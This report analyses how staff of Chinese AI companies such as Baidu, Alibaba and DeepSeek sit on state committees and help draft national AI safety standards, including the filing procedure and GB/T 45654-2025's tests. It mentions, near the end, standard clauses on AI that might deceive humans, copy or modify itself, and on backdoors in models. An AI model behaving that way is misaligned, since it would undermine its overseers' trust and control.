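# Chinese AI company researchers in state policymaking and standard-setting

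## The bodies that make Chinese AI policy and where companies enter

Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all offer chatbots to the Chinese public, and all three helped write the national safety standard for such services. The preface to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 41 companies, universities and state institutes that helped draft the standard, including Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud subsidiary. The standard covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Officials and outside testers use it as a reference when they judge whether these services, including the three companies' own, are safe.

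The list proves little more than that they took part. It does not show who proposed which clause, or whether the text would have been different without them. Staff of Chinese AI developers also sit on government expert committees, comment on draft rules and sign safety pledges organised by state-linked bodies, and their influence in these roles is equally uncertain. They may shape what the state decides, or only supply technical labour for decisions that officials would have taken anyway.

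### Who does what

Several bodies share responsibility for AI policy in China, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the science ministry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, an analysis of the planned talks between Washington and Beijing on AI safety, concludes that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who know how to test models tend to be outside the agencies that have power. Such a gap would give officials a reason to rely on company staff, though this is an inference, since the analysis concerns diplomacy and not the drafting of standards.

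| Body | What it is | Work on AI | Where company staff enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Main regulator of the internet, data and public AI services | Writes rules, runs filing | Comments on draft rules |
| MIIT | Industry ministry | Promotes the industry, issues industry standards | Seats on its standards committees |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Science ministry | Research policy and research ethics | Seats on expert committees |
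| Standardization Administration | National standards authority, within the market regulator | Issues national standards | Indirectly, through technical committees |
| TC260 | National technical committee on cybersecurity, under CAC guidance | Writes many AI safety standards | Drafting |
| China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) | Institute under MIIT | Runs committee secretariats, leads drafting | Drafting alongside its staff |
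| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under MIIT | Research reports, safety tests | Joint projects |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Industry body under MIIT guidance, close to CAICT | Benchmarks, norms, pledges | Membership and signatures |

The CAC has two names because it is both the office of a Communist Party commission and a state agency. It has been slow to add binding law since its rules on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, argues that the CAC maintains its influence through TC260, particularly through a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the CAC's September 2025 announcement of the framework's second version, the CAC gave guidance, the national cyber-emergency centre organised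 the work, and AI institutions, research institutes and companies wrote the text together.

CESI gets less attention than the ministries but does much of the drafting. It is listed first among the 41 organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. According to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), several committees besides TC260 share the work. TC28 (information technology) and MIIT's own AI committee handle machine learning, large language models and agents, and TC609 handles datasets. MIIT's new committee for green and low-carbon standards, a neighbouring field, shows how such committees include companies. Its 71 members come from government departments, research institutes, universities, industry associations and leading companies, and CESI runs the secretariat, according to Yicai's news item *工业和信息化部绿色低碳标准化技术委员会成立* (2026).

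Companies also enter international standard-setting through the state. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) reports a market-regulation official as saying that the regulator had organised leading companies and research institutes to lead work on 29 basic international AI standards.

CAICT and the AIIA are less directly involved in formal rulemaking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, says CAICT may have the largest public output on AI governance of any Chinese government-backed think tank. In April 2024, CAICT and the AIIA launched a joint safety benchmark, a set of test questions for models. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, offers companies a framework for their own practice. The benchmark and framework are not binding, but this work gives company staff regular opportunities to meet people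 who work for the ministry.

### From law to group standard

How much a company gains by shaping a text depends on the kind of text. Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest. In early 2025 Concordia AI could not say when, or whether, a first draft of a general AI law would appear. The State Council's regulations rank next, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue and companies must obey. The main departmental rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services of July 2023. The reference list in the Chinese original of the 2025 standard, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), names seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures: the CAC, MIIT, the science ministry, the police ministry, and the authorities for economic planning, education and broadcasting.

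Standards come in several grades, shown by the code on the cover. "GB", short for the Chinese for "national standard", marks a mandatory one, such as GB 45438-2025, the market regulator's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), which prescribes how to label AI-generated content and took effect in September 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which is formally voluntary. The service standard that Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to write, GB/T 45654-2025, is in this grade, as is its companion on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025).

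A technical committee can also publish a technical document under its own name, without waiting for a national standard. TC260 did this in 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and GB/T 45654-2025 builds on that document. Ministries issue industry standards for the sectors they oversee, as MIIT does for telecommunications and electronics.

Associations publish group standards. In 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China published one on AI services for minors, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*. Its drafters include the computer maker Lenovo, two law firms and a newspaper. It incorporates the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 by reference, so wording that companies help put into a national standard can also become part of a group standard.

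Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, China issued more than 40 national AI standards, according to TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, which cites the Standardization Administration. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) reports that a vice minister of MIIT spoke two months later of nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, but it gives no breakdown by type.

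### How filing gives a voluntary standard force

Under the Interim Measures, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and go through filing if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice the phrase takes in public chatbots and image generators. The city of Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the sequence:

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
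2. It prepares its papers according to the form and a set of assessment points. They include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts, some with its extra moderation layer switched on and some without, so that officials can also see what the model produces unscreened.
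4. The provincial office reviews the papers and runs its own safety test. If the model fails, the company changes the papers or the model and submits again.
5. The national CAC reviews the papers a second time and makes a technical review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

An app that just calls a model that has already passed needs only registration with the local office, not a safety assessment report.

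The Guangzhou guide does not mention GB/T 45654-2025, but the standard applies through the documents submitted in steps 2 and 3. Under section 4 of the 2024 TC260 document, providers that file should assess their service by the method in chapter 9 and submit the report. The 2025 standard is less direct. Its introduction lists support for filing and testing as a purpose, but its appendix of reference methods sets minimum sizes for the same items that the Guangzhou office collects, with at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. Concordia AI, relying on a Chinese consultancy and other analysts, reports that the assessment tests a model on the risks in the TC260 document and that regulators must have access to the model before release. It compares the procedure to licensing. A company would not break the law just by ignoring the standard, but it would have trouble getting the filing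 number it needs to lawfully offer a public chatbot.

In a note to their English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation text, editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter measures. They cited the fierce competition among Chinese developers and the speed at which those developers replace their models.

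Many products have now gone through this procedure. Concordia AI counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. The latest official notice, the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports a total of 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026, plus another 955 apps and functions that had only been registered.

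### The companies and their experts

A handful of developers recur in the committee lists, standards and pledges:

- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and the ERNIE models.
- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models.
- Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, and develops the Pangu models.
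- ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download.
- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up with chatbots and video generators.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the chatbot Kimi.
- 01.AI is the start-up of the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

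Official documents use companies' legal names, which readers may not recognise. Zhipu is listed among the drafters of the 2024 TC260 document as Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology, and is not among the 41 drafting organisations of 2025. One Shanghai firm has the same Chinese name on both lists, but the English translation of the 2024 text calls it "Glow-AI" and that of the 2025 text calls it MiniMax.

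A company expert is any employee of an AI developer who advises the state or helps write its standards, whether a researcher, an executive or a standards manager. A company researcher is a company expert whose main work is building or studying AI systems. A researcher can speak from direct knowledge of how models behave, while a standards manager may know mainly what compliance costs and what regulators tend to ask for. Both kinds of knowledge are useful to a drafting group, but only the researcher's is scientific authority in the usual sense. The record seldom shows which company experts are researchers. GB/T 45654-2025, for example, lists 84 main drafters without their employers or job titles.

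### Expert authority and four ways of taking part

Political scientists have a standard account of how experts come to hold authority over policy. Peter Haas, in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), described the epistemic community, a network of professionals whose claim to knowledge in some field policymakers accept as authoritative. Its members share four things:

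- principles, meaning values that give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it
- tests of validity, so that they agree on what counts as good evidence
- a common policy aim to which they apply their skill

Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would keep pressing for what benefits it. That is a demanding test for company employees, and a list of drafters cannot show whether they pass it.

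What company experts can do depends on how they participate. Those with a seat on a committee learn early what officials plan and have repeated contact with them. On a standards committee, they may also have a vote on whether a text goes forward, while on an advisory committee they can only give advice. A membership list shows who has this access, but not how they use it.

Company staff work most directly on a standard's wording when they help draft it, and a threshold or definition can determine how much a rule costs to follow. But the committee and the Standardization Administration decide whether to issue the standard.

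Consultation is weaker because officials who invite companies to a meeting or publish a draft for comment are free to disregard the replies. If the final text changes as a company wanted, the company's comment may be the cause, but other commenters or another ministry may have asked for the same change.

A pledge, by contrast, commits its signatories but gives them no say over any state text. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments that the AIIA announced in December 2024. Four months later the market regulator issued GB/T 45654-2025, which lists DeepSeek among its drafters. Only the drafting role let the company's staff help shape something regulators use.

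## Company seats on government expert committees

A committee seat is the best-documented way for company staff to take part in Chinese AI policy, because ministries publish the names. In December 2024 MIIT announced a 41-member committee to write industry standards for AI, the first technical committee that the ministry had set up itself. Feng, in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*, gives the posts of four company members:

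| Member | Employer | Post | Type of company expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma Yanjun | Baidu | General manager, AI technology ecosystem | Executive |
| Zhu Hongru (Judy Zhu) | Alibaba | Vice-president for standardisation operations, cloud unit | Standards manager |
| Jiang Jie | Tencent | Vice-president overseeing the AI Lab | Executive in charge of research |
| You Fang | Huawei | Director of the standardisation department | Standards manager |

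Judging by these posts, none of the four is a company researcher, although Jiang runs a laboratory with many such researchers. Two of the four work on standards full time.

The committee also has members from the AI developers SenseTime and iFlytek, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, the chip designer Moore Threads, the carmaker Changan and the three state telecommunications carriers. TechNode also lists the robot maker Unitree. Companies therefore hold at least 13 of the 41 seats. The real figure is probably higher, because news reports focus on well-known names. Peking University and Tsinghua University also have members on the committee.

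### How people get a seat

Under MIIT's founding plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, the ministry would invite an "authoritative expert" as chair and experts from research institutions as vice-chairs. Experts from AI companies would be ordinary members, alongside people from universities, research institutes, associations and third-party bodies. CAICT, the ministry's think tank, would host and fund the secretariat.

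The secretariat matters because it does the work between meetings. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Military-Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, which analyzes a sister committee for humanoid robots, describes the secretary-general as the person who shapes the agenda and builds consensus. The AI committee's secretary-general is Wei Kai of CAICT, and its chair is Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting and, according to its 2025 presentation, does "technical lobbying" there. If the AI committee works like the humanoid robot committee, company members mostly respond to an agenda that a ministry institute has prepared.

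Some committees look for candidates in public. The national committee for integrated circuits asked for expert nominations to a working group on AI chips. MIIT also publishes proposed membership lists before it sets up a group. In September 2025, it took comments for about five weeks on a list for a group on service-oriented manufacturing. These lists can change. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reported 65 proposed members for the robot committee, but the final list has 76. The two lists don't show whether the extra members asked for a seat, someone else proposed them, or the ministry had not finished choosing.

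Terms on national committees can last several years. The current vehicle standards committee, for instance, serves from 2026 to 2030. A company that misses one round of appointments may have to wait for the next, unless the committee adds members mid-term, as the national AI subcommittee did in 2024.

Members also make some decisions together. At the AI committee's first meeting, on 27 December 2024, they approved its charter, secretariat rules, procedure for drafting and revising standards, and priorities for 2025, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. MIIT's new committee for industrial software approved similar documents when it first met in October 2026, as ITHome reported in *工业和信息化部工业软件标准化技术委员会成立* (2026). Approval at an opening session is weak evidence of members' power, though, because neither report gives a vote count or mentions an objection, and the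 ministry issues the finished industry standards.

### Who holds the other seats

Full rosters are available for two related committees: TC28, the national committee for information technology, whose subcommittee SC42 handles AI, and MIIT's committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body). The table counts the names on each roster by type of employer, using SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) and *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

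| Employer | TC28 | Humanoid robot committee |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 55 | 40 |
| Civilian universities | 20 | 14 |
| Research institutes, state centres and associations | 18 | 21 |
| Government departments | 8 | 1 |
| Armed forces | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 114 | 76 |

Some employers are hard to classify. The company figure for TC28 includes a subsidiary of CESI, the ministry institute that provides the secretary-general. The figure for the robot committee includes five regional innovation centres organised as companies, at least two of which are state-owned. Companies would still hold about half the seats on both committees if these employers were classified differently.

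On TC28, however, most of those companies do not develop large AI models. They include banks, power companies, an oil company and two makers of printers and printing supplies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime and iFlytek have one seat each, or seven out of 114. Microsoft and the American chip designer AMD also have one each, through their Chinese subsidiaries. Even if the AI developers all agreed, they could not carry a decision on their own, and they would often disagree. Huawei and Moore Threads, for example, are both on MIIT's AI committee and sell competing chips.

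The state also keeps the top posts on TC28. Its chair and three of its five vice-chairs come from MIIT. The other two vice-chairs come from the agency for the defence industry and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

People from companies hold higher posts on the humanoid robot committee. Its chair is MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, but the vice-chairs include Wang Xingxing, founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the robot maker AGIBOT. MIIT's plan for the committee had proposed officials, heads of research institutes and well-known academicians for the leading posts, with company experts as ordinary members. The ministry evidently treats such plans as flexible. It may have wanted the industry's best-known founders near the top, or the founders may have pressed for the posts.

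### Seats and memberships

SC42's membership extends well beyond its committee. It began in 2020 with 48 members, including people from Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and Alibaba Cloud, according to EqualOcean's *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'*. By July 2025 it had 62 expert members, 602 enterprise members and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). CESI runs its secretariat.

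MIIT's AI committee has the same two layers, with 41 seats above eight working groups and more than 800 member organisations. Over 500 people attended its plenary in December 2025. A company that announces it has "joined" a national AI committee may hold one of a few dozen seats or one of several hundred memberships. Memberships are far easier to get, and SC42 alone admits about 58 new enterprise members a year.

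A company can also lead work without sitting on the committee that oversees it. In July 2023 Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the cybersecurity company 360 took the lead in a national task force on standards for large models. This role is narrower than a committee seat, but it involves a company in early drafting, before definitions are settled. Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba got seats on MIIT's committee in 2024.

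For companies with public chatbots, TC260 is probably the most important committee, because its texts are used in the safety assessments that filing requires. A company that helps draft a TC260 standard does not necessarily have a seat on the committee. DeepSeek, for example, is listed among the drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, but this does not prove that anyone from the company sits on TC260 or has a vote there.

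Company experts also sit on advisory committees. The science ministry set up a strategic advisory committee on AI in 2017 and a committee on AI governance in 2019, which published eight principles for responsible AI that June. The Shanghai Stock Exchange has a science and technology advisory committee, and the list of candidates for its third term includes Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, and Unitree's Wang Xingxing. Unlike the standards rosters, this list gives job titles, so readers can tell technical leaders from standards managers.

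### Where are the newer model developers?

Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no seat on TC28 or the robot committee. Neither Feng nor TechNode mentions them as members of MIIT's AI committee, but both name only some of its 41 members.

Timing may explain part of this, since MIIT chose its AI committee before DeepSeek became world-famous in January 2025. But TC28's more recent roster also leaves out all three. The companies may also lack staff to spare for committee work, whereas established firms such as Huawei have whole departments for it. Size cannot be the full explanation, because ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, is missing from both full rosters too. ByteDance may have chosen not to seek a seat, or may have sought one and failed.

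The lack of a committee seat does not stop these companies from working on a text. DeepSeek and Zhipu have each helped to draft a safety text for chatbots, and any of the companies could also be among the hundreds of organisations in the working groups. A seat would, however, give them a say over a committee's programme and its finished drafts.

Companies also have seats on other committees formed or renewed since 2025. SESEC found that the new vehicle committee has fewer government and academic seats and more company members, including iFlytek and the phone and car maker Xiaomi, though the South Korean carmaker Hyundai lost its seat. Provinces are also setting up committees. Local technology companies sit on Fujian's first AI standards committee, which has 45 members and a chair from a provincial research centre, according to the Fujian Administration for Market Regulation's *第一届福建省人工智能标准化技术委员会（SAFJ/TC39）组成方案*.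 These provincial committees could let smaller companies take part in standard-setting, although provincial standards apply less widely than national ones.

### Individual expert or company delegate?

It is often hard to tell whether a committee member speaks as an individual expert or for an employer. Membership lists from the IEEE, an international engineering association that also writes standards, make this clearer. *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* lists people individually, some under Alibaba or Huawei and others as "Self". *P1937.7 Working Group Members* (2023), which covers another IEEE group, lists organisations as the voting members, each with a named representative, so Huawei itself is a member and its employee acts for it.

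Chinese rosters list each member's name and workplace, which doesn't show whether the seat belongs to the person or the company. The official wording suggests it belongs to the person. MIIT's founding plan refers to "experts" from companies rather than to the companies themselves, and SC42 counts its expert members separately from its enterprise members.

The appointments suggest that seats belong to companies rather than to individual experts. You Fang holds Huawei's seat on MIIT's AI committee, on TC28 and on the robot committee. Few people specialize in language models, general information technology and walking robots at once, so You Fang more likely qualifies for all three by running Huawei's standards department. Baidu may be choosing a specialist for each subject, since three different people (Ma Yanjun, Chen Shangyi and Zhang Wei) hold its seats, but it too is represented on all three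 committees.

CESI has kept the post of TC28 secretary-general. Fan Kefeng, a CESI vice-president, held it in July 2025, and the roster for the new term lists Liu Xiangang, another CESI vice-president.

A member's change of jobs would be a good test of whether a committee seat belongs to the person or the company. If the member keeps the seat, the committee wanted that person's knowledge, but if the old employer sends a replacement, the seat was effectively the company's. No such case is known among the four company members whose posts Feng reported.

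On present evidence, the standards managers are best understood as company delegates. Some scientists are harder to classify. Lin Dahua, who holds SenseTime's seat on TC28, is a SenseTime employee, but he is also a well-known computer-vision researcher who might have been invited without the company behind him. A scientist with an independent reputation could perhaps pass Haas's test by withdrawing from a debate when the evidence turned against their position, but a company would probably replace a delegate who did so before the next meeting.

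### From a seat to influence

A full roster shows who has access and who holds the leading posts. It can also reveal overlaps, such as You Fang's three seats, that give a company a view of several fields at once. It can't show whether a member attended, spoke or changed anyone's mind.

Much of the argument over standards seems to happen below the committee level, in working groups and seminars. SESEC's account of SC42's July 2025 meetings describes "many controversies" in the working group on computing infrastructure over the names of standards and which technical specifications to include. At a seminar on AI models for industry, participants offered comments that would largely change the drafts, including their titles, definitions and scope. These disputes over content suggest that the process is more than a formality. SESEC does not identify who raised the objections, so they could have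 come from companies, universities or state institutes.

More people can also take part at the working level than sit on the committee. More than 100 experts from over 70 companies, universities and institutes helped write a recent series of seven national standards on how AI agents connect with one another, according to an MIIT official quoted in Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026). SC42 had fewer expert members than that a year earlier. Some of the people who shaped the text must therefore have had no seat, and some committee members may have done little.

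Other bodies can also alter a draft. MIIT's AI committee coordinates its preliminary review of standards with the China Communications Standards Association, an industry body whose chairman, Wen Ku, also advises the committee. A company that loses an argument in one body may be able to raise it again in the other, and neither membership list would show the attempt.

To show that a company member changed a standard, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each and a record of who made them. Minutes or vote counts would help show how the committee reached its final decision. Without such records, a roster shows at most that a company had the opportunity to influence the result. Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek each have a seat on all three committees, so they have that opportunity repeatedly.

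## Writing the standards for generative AI services

In 18 months, TC260 and the national standards authorities published four versions of an important standard, the basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Anyone can compare the successive drafts.

| Date | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First draft | Open to public comment for two weeks |
| February 2024 | TC260-003 | Technical document of the committee |
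| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Open to public comment for 60 days |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended national standard, in force since 1 November 2025 |

English titles of these texts use either "safety" or "security" because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The four versions show which duties developers gained and lost, but provide much less evidence of who asked for each change.

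### How the text became a national standard

A Chinese national standard normally passes through six steps, and this one went from the call for drafters to approval in under 14 months.

1. A committee or another body proposes a standard and explains why it is needed and feasible, and the standards authorities decide whether to approve the project. TC260 proposed this one itself.
2. The committee recruits drafters. On 4 March 2024, days after releasing its technical document, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard on the same subject. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Call for Participation in Standard Compilation for Generative AI Services*, participants had to complete the tasks that the lead organisation gave them and attend drafting meetings on time.
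3. The drafting group writes a text. TC260's rules on participation, which SESEC posted in English in 2019, make the lead organisation responsible for drafting and revision.
4. The committee publishes the draft for comment. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation TC260 draft standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial* dates this consultation from 23 May to 22 July 2024.
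5. Experts review the revised draft and can recommend further changes. The preface to the final standard does not name them.
6. The authorities approve and issue the standard. They did so on 25 April 2025, although TC260 put the text on its website only on 30 June. A standard usually comes up for review after five years.

The lead organisation has considerable power in this procedure because it assigns the work. One company might draft a whole section while another only supplies test questions, and the preface would list both as drafting organisations.

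The timing also limited what newcomers could do. TC260 published the draft national standard about ten weeks after it called for drafters, and most of that draft follows the February document closely. Two of the best-known rules, the 5 percent limit on illegal or harmful training data and the list of 31 risk types, were already in the October 2023 draft, according to Digital Policy Alert. DeepSeek is not among the drafters of the February 2024 document, so its staff probably had no part in writing either rule, unless they sent in comments or helped informally.

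### The drafting organisations

Of the 41 drafting organisations of the final standard, 23 are companies. The February 2024 document names 35, of which 17 are companies.

| Type of organisation | February 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 | 23 |
| Universities | 8 | 8 |
| State institutes, centres and laboratories | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 41 |

All the net growth therefore came from companies, whose share of the list rose from just under half to 56 percent. The top of the list hardly changed. In both versions, CESI is first and the national cyber-emergency centre second. In 2025, Zhejiang University, Zhongguancun Laboratory, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center and Fudan University took the next four places. Baidu is seventh in both versions, ahead of every other company. If the order reflects how much each organisation contributed, state institutes and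 academics did most of the work.

Eleven companies appear on both lists, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, iFlytek and MiniMax. Twelve others joined for the national standard, including DeepSeek, 01.AI, the video platform Kuaishou, the phone maker Oppo, and the security companies Qihoo 360 and Sangfor.

Six companies had dropped out by the 2025 list, including Zhipu, SenseTime, Baichuan AI and the state carrier China Unicom. Because they left together, a simpler explanation than Zhipu losing official favour is that the companies did not answer the March 2024 call or could not spare the staff.

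Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI are on neither list, though all three run popular chatbots. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, has since helped write TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI.

### Tracing drafters to their employers

Five of the final standard's 84 main drafters can be identified as likely company experts by matching the Chinese characters of their names to contributor lists that give employers. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published these lists in *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards, and in *发展负责任的生成式人工智能*, a report on responsible generative AI.

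| Drafter | Employer | Drafter's place among the 84 | Employer's place among the 41 | Also named in February 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Juntao | Alibaba | 24 | 8 | Yes |
| Hu Yongqi | Lenovo | 44 | 12 | No |
| Lin Guanchen | Ant Group | 45 | 13 | Yes |
| Qiao Yuping | iFlytek | 47 | 14 | No |
| Mei Jingqing | Enflame, a chip designer | 48 | 33 | Yes |

In each case the employer is also a drafting organisation, so a chance match of names is unlikely. The five people are also listed in the same order as their employers. Bao Chenfu, a drafter of both versions, is probably from Baidu, and the order supports this. Bao is 22nd in the 2025 list of drafters, two places before Alibaba's Peng, and Baidu comes directly before Alibaba Cloud in the list of organisations. This evidence is only circumstantial, because academics do not fit the pattern. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political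 Science and Law is 14th among the drafters, but the university is 21st among the organisations.

Matching names in the Latin alphabet would be much riskier. The final standard lists a Shi Lin (石琳), and the World Internet Conference report on generative AI lists a Shi Lin (石霖) at CAICT. These are probably two people, because the characters differ and CAICT is not a drafting organisation of the standard.

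iFlytek seems to have changed its drafter. The February 2024 document names Wang Shijin, who appears under iFlytek in the World Internet Conference report. The 2025 standard does not name Wang but does name Qiao Yuping. If Qiao replaced Wang, the place in the drafting group belonged in practice to the company.

Of the 60 people named in the February 2024 document, 34 are also named in the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Peng and Lin appear again in TC260's 2026 draft guide, whose first three drafters, Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, are also listed first in the national standard. A company expert who works repeatedly with the same lead drafters can build trust and learn what they will accept. This may give the expert more influence than any single comment on a draft, but the published versions don't show it.

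### How the main tests work

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) requires developers to check a source before collecting training data from it. For example, a developer who wants to train a chatbot on posts from a web forum must first take a random sample and count the posts with "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 of the 31 risk types. If 40 posts out of 1,000 contain such material, the rate is 4 percent and the developer may collect the forum's data.

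The developer checks the data again after collecting it. If 60 of 1,000 sampled posts fail, the 6 percent rate exceeds the 5 percent limit, and the developer may not train on any of the forum's posts. The standard does not set the size of either sample, so a developer could use a small one and get an unreliable result.

Developers must filter all their training data, even data from sources that pass. An appendix describes how to check the filtered data. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10 percent of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

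The 31 risk types fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, including breaches of copyright and trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation
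- two failures in sensitive services such as medicine, where an answer is badly wrong or of no help

Only the last two types do not count as illegal and unhealthy information in the training data.

After building the chatbot, the developer tests its answers with its own bank of at least 2,000 questions. Each of the 17 types in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870.

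Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also check a sample of at least 1,000 answers with keyword filters or a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A chatbot with 80 unsafe answers out of 1,000 in the manual check and 120 out of 1,000 in the automatic one fails, because its pass rate in the second check is only 88 percent. The rule applies to the model's raw output, so a developer cannot get a weak model through by filtering its answers afterward.

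There is no separate pass mark for each risk, however. If ten of the 1,000 questions concern dangers to a person's physical or mental health, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to all ten, its score falls by one percentage point. A chatbot can therefore pass comfortably while failing every question about one type of harm.

Two further tests stop a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Assessors draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 285 of the first 300 and at most 15 of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system and history, so a model that refuses all political questions could also fail.

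Much of this requires practical knowledge of models, for example to assess whether a 90 percent pass rate is achievable and whether a classifier can recognise all 31 risks. Company researchers are well placed to judge this, but so are the university and laboratory scientists on the list.

### What changed between the versions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated all four versions. The first draft, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), contains several rules that TC260 softened within five months. The draft said that generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", a requirement no chatbot could meet. The February 2024 document instead requires technical measures to reduce errors. TC260 also dropped a blacklist of data sources and a requirement to file again after important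 model updates.

Another early rule barred developers from doing research and development on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that had not gone through filing. In February 2024 TC260 narrowed the rule to services offered to the public and built on another company's model, so a laboratory could experiment with an unfiled foreign model without breaching the document.

TC260 also added burdens in the February version, with new clauses on chip supply and on long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

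The next table compares TC260's February 2024 document with the State Administration for Market Regulation's May 2024 draft and the final standard. "Must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Subject | February 2024 | May 2024 draft | April 2025 | Burden since February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services built on another company's foundation model | Must use a filed model | No clause | No clause | Lower |
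| Long-term risks | Must pay close attention | No clause | No clause | Lower |
| Signatures on an in-house safety assessment | Three responsible people must sign | No clause | No clause | Lower |
| Users who repeatedly enter illegal content | Must act after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number | Provider sets the number | Lower |
| Supply of chips and software | Must assess its security | Must assess its security | No clause | Lower |
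| Copyright and other intellectual property | Must identify main risks before training | Must identify main risks before training | Must not infringe | Lower |
| Working time for people who label data | Must be adequate | Must be adequate | No clause | Lower |
| Labelling rules for all 31 risks | Must have them | Must have them | Should have them | Lower |
| 90 percent pass rate for outputs | Required | In a reference appendix | Required | Same |
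| Hidden backdoors in a model | No clause | Must monitor inputs for backdoor attacks | Must inspect the model regularly | Higher |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | No clause | No clause | Must have a safety module and updates | Higher |
| Coverage of the question bank | All 31 risks | Also all media | Also all media and languages | Higher, in a reference appendix |

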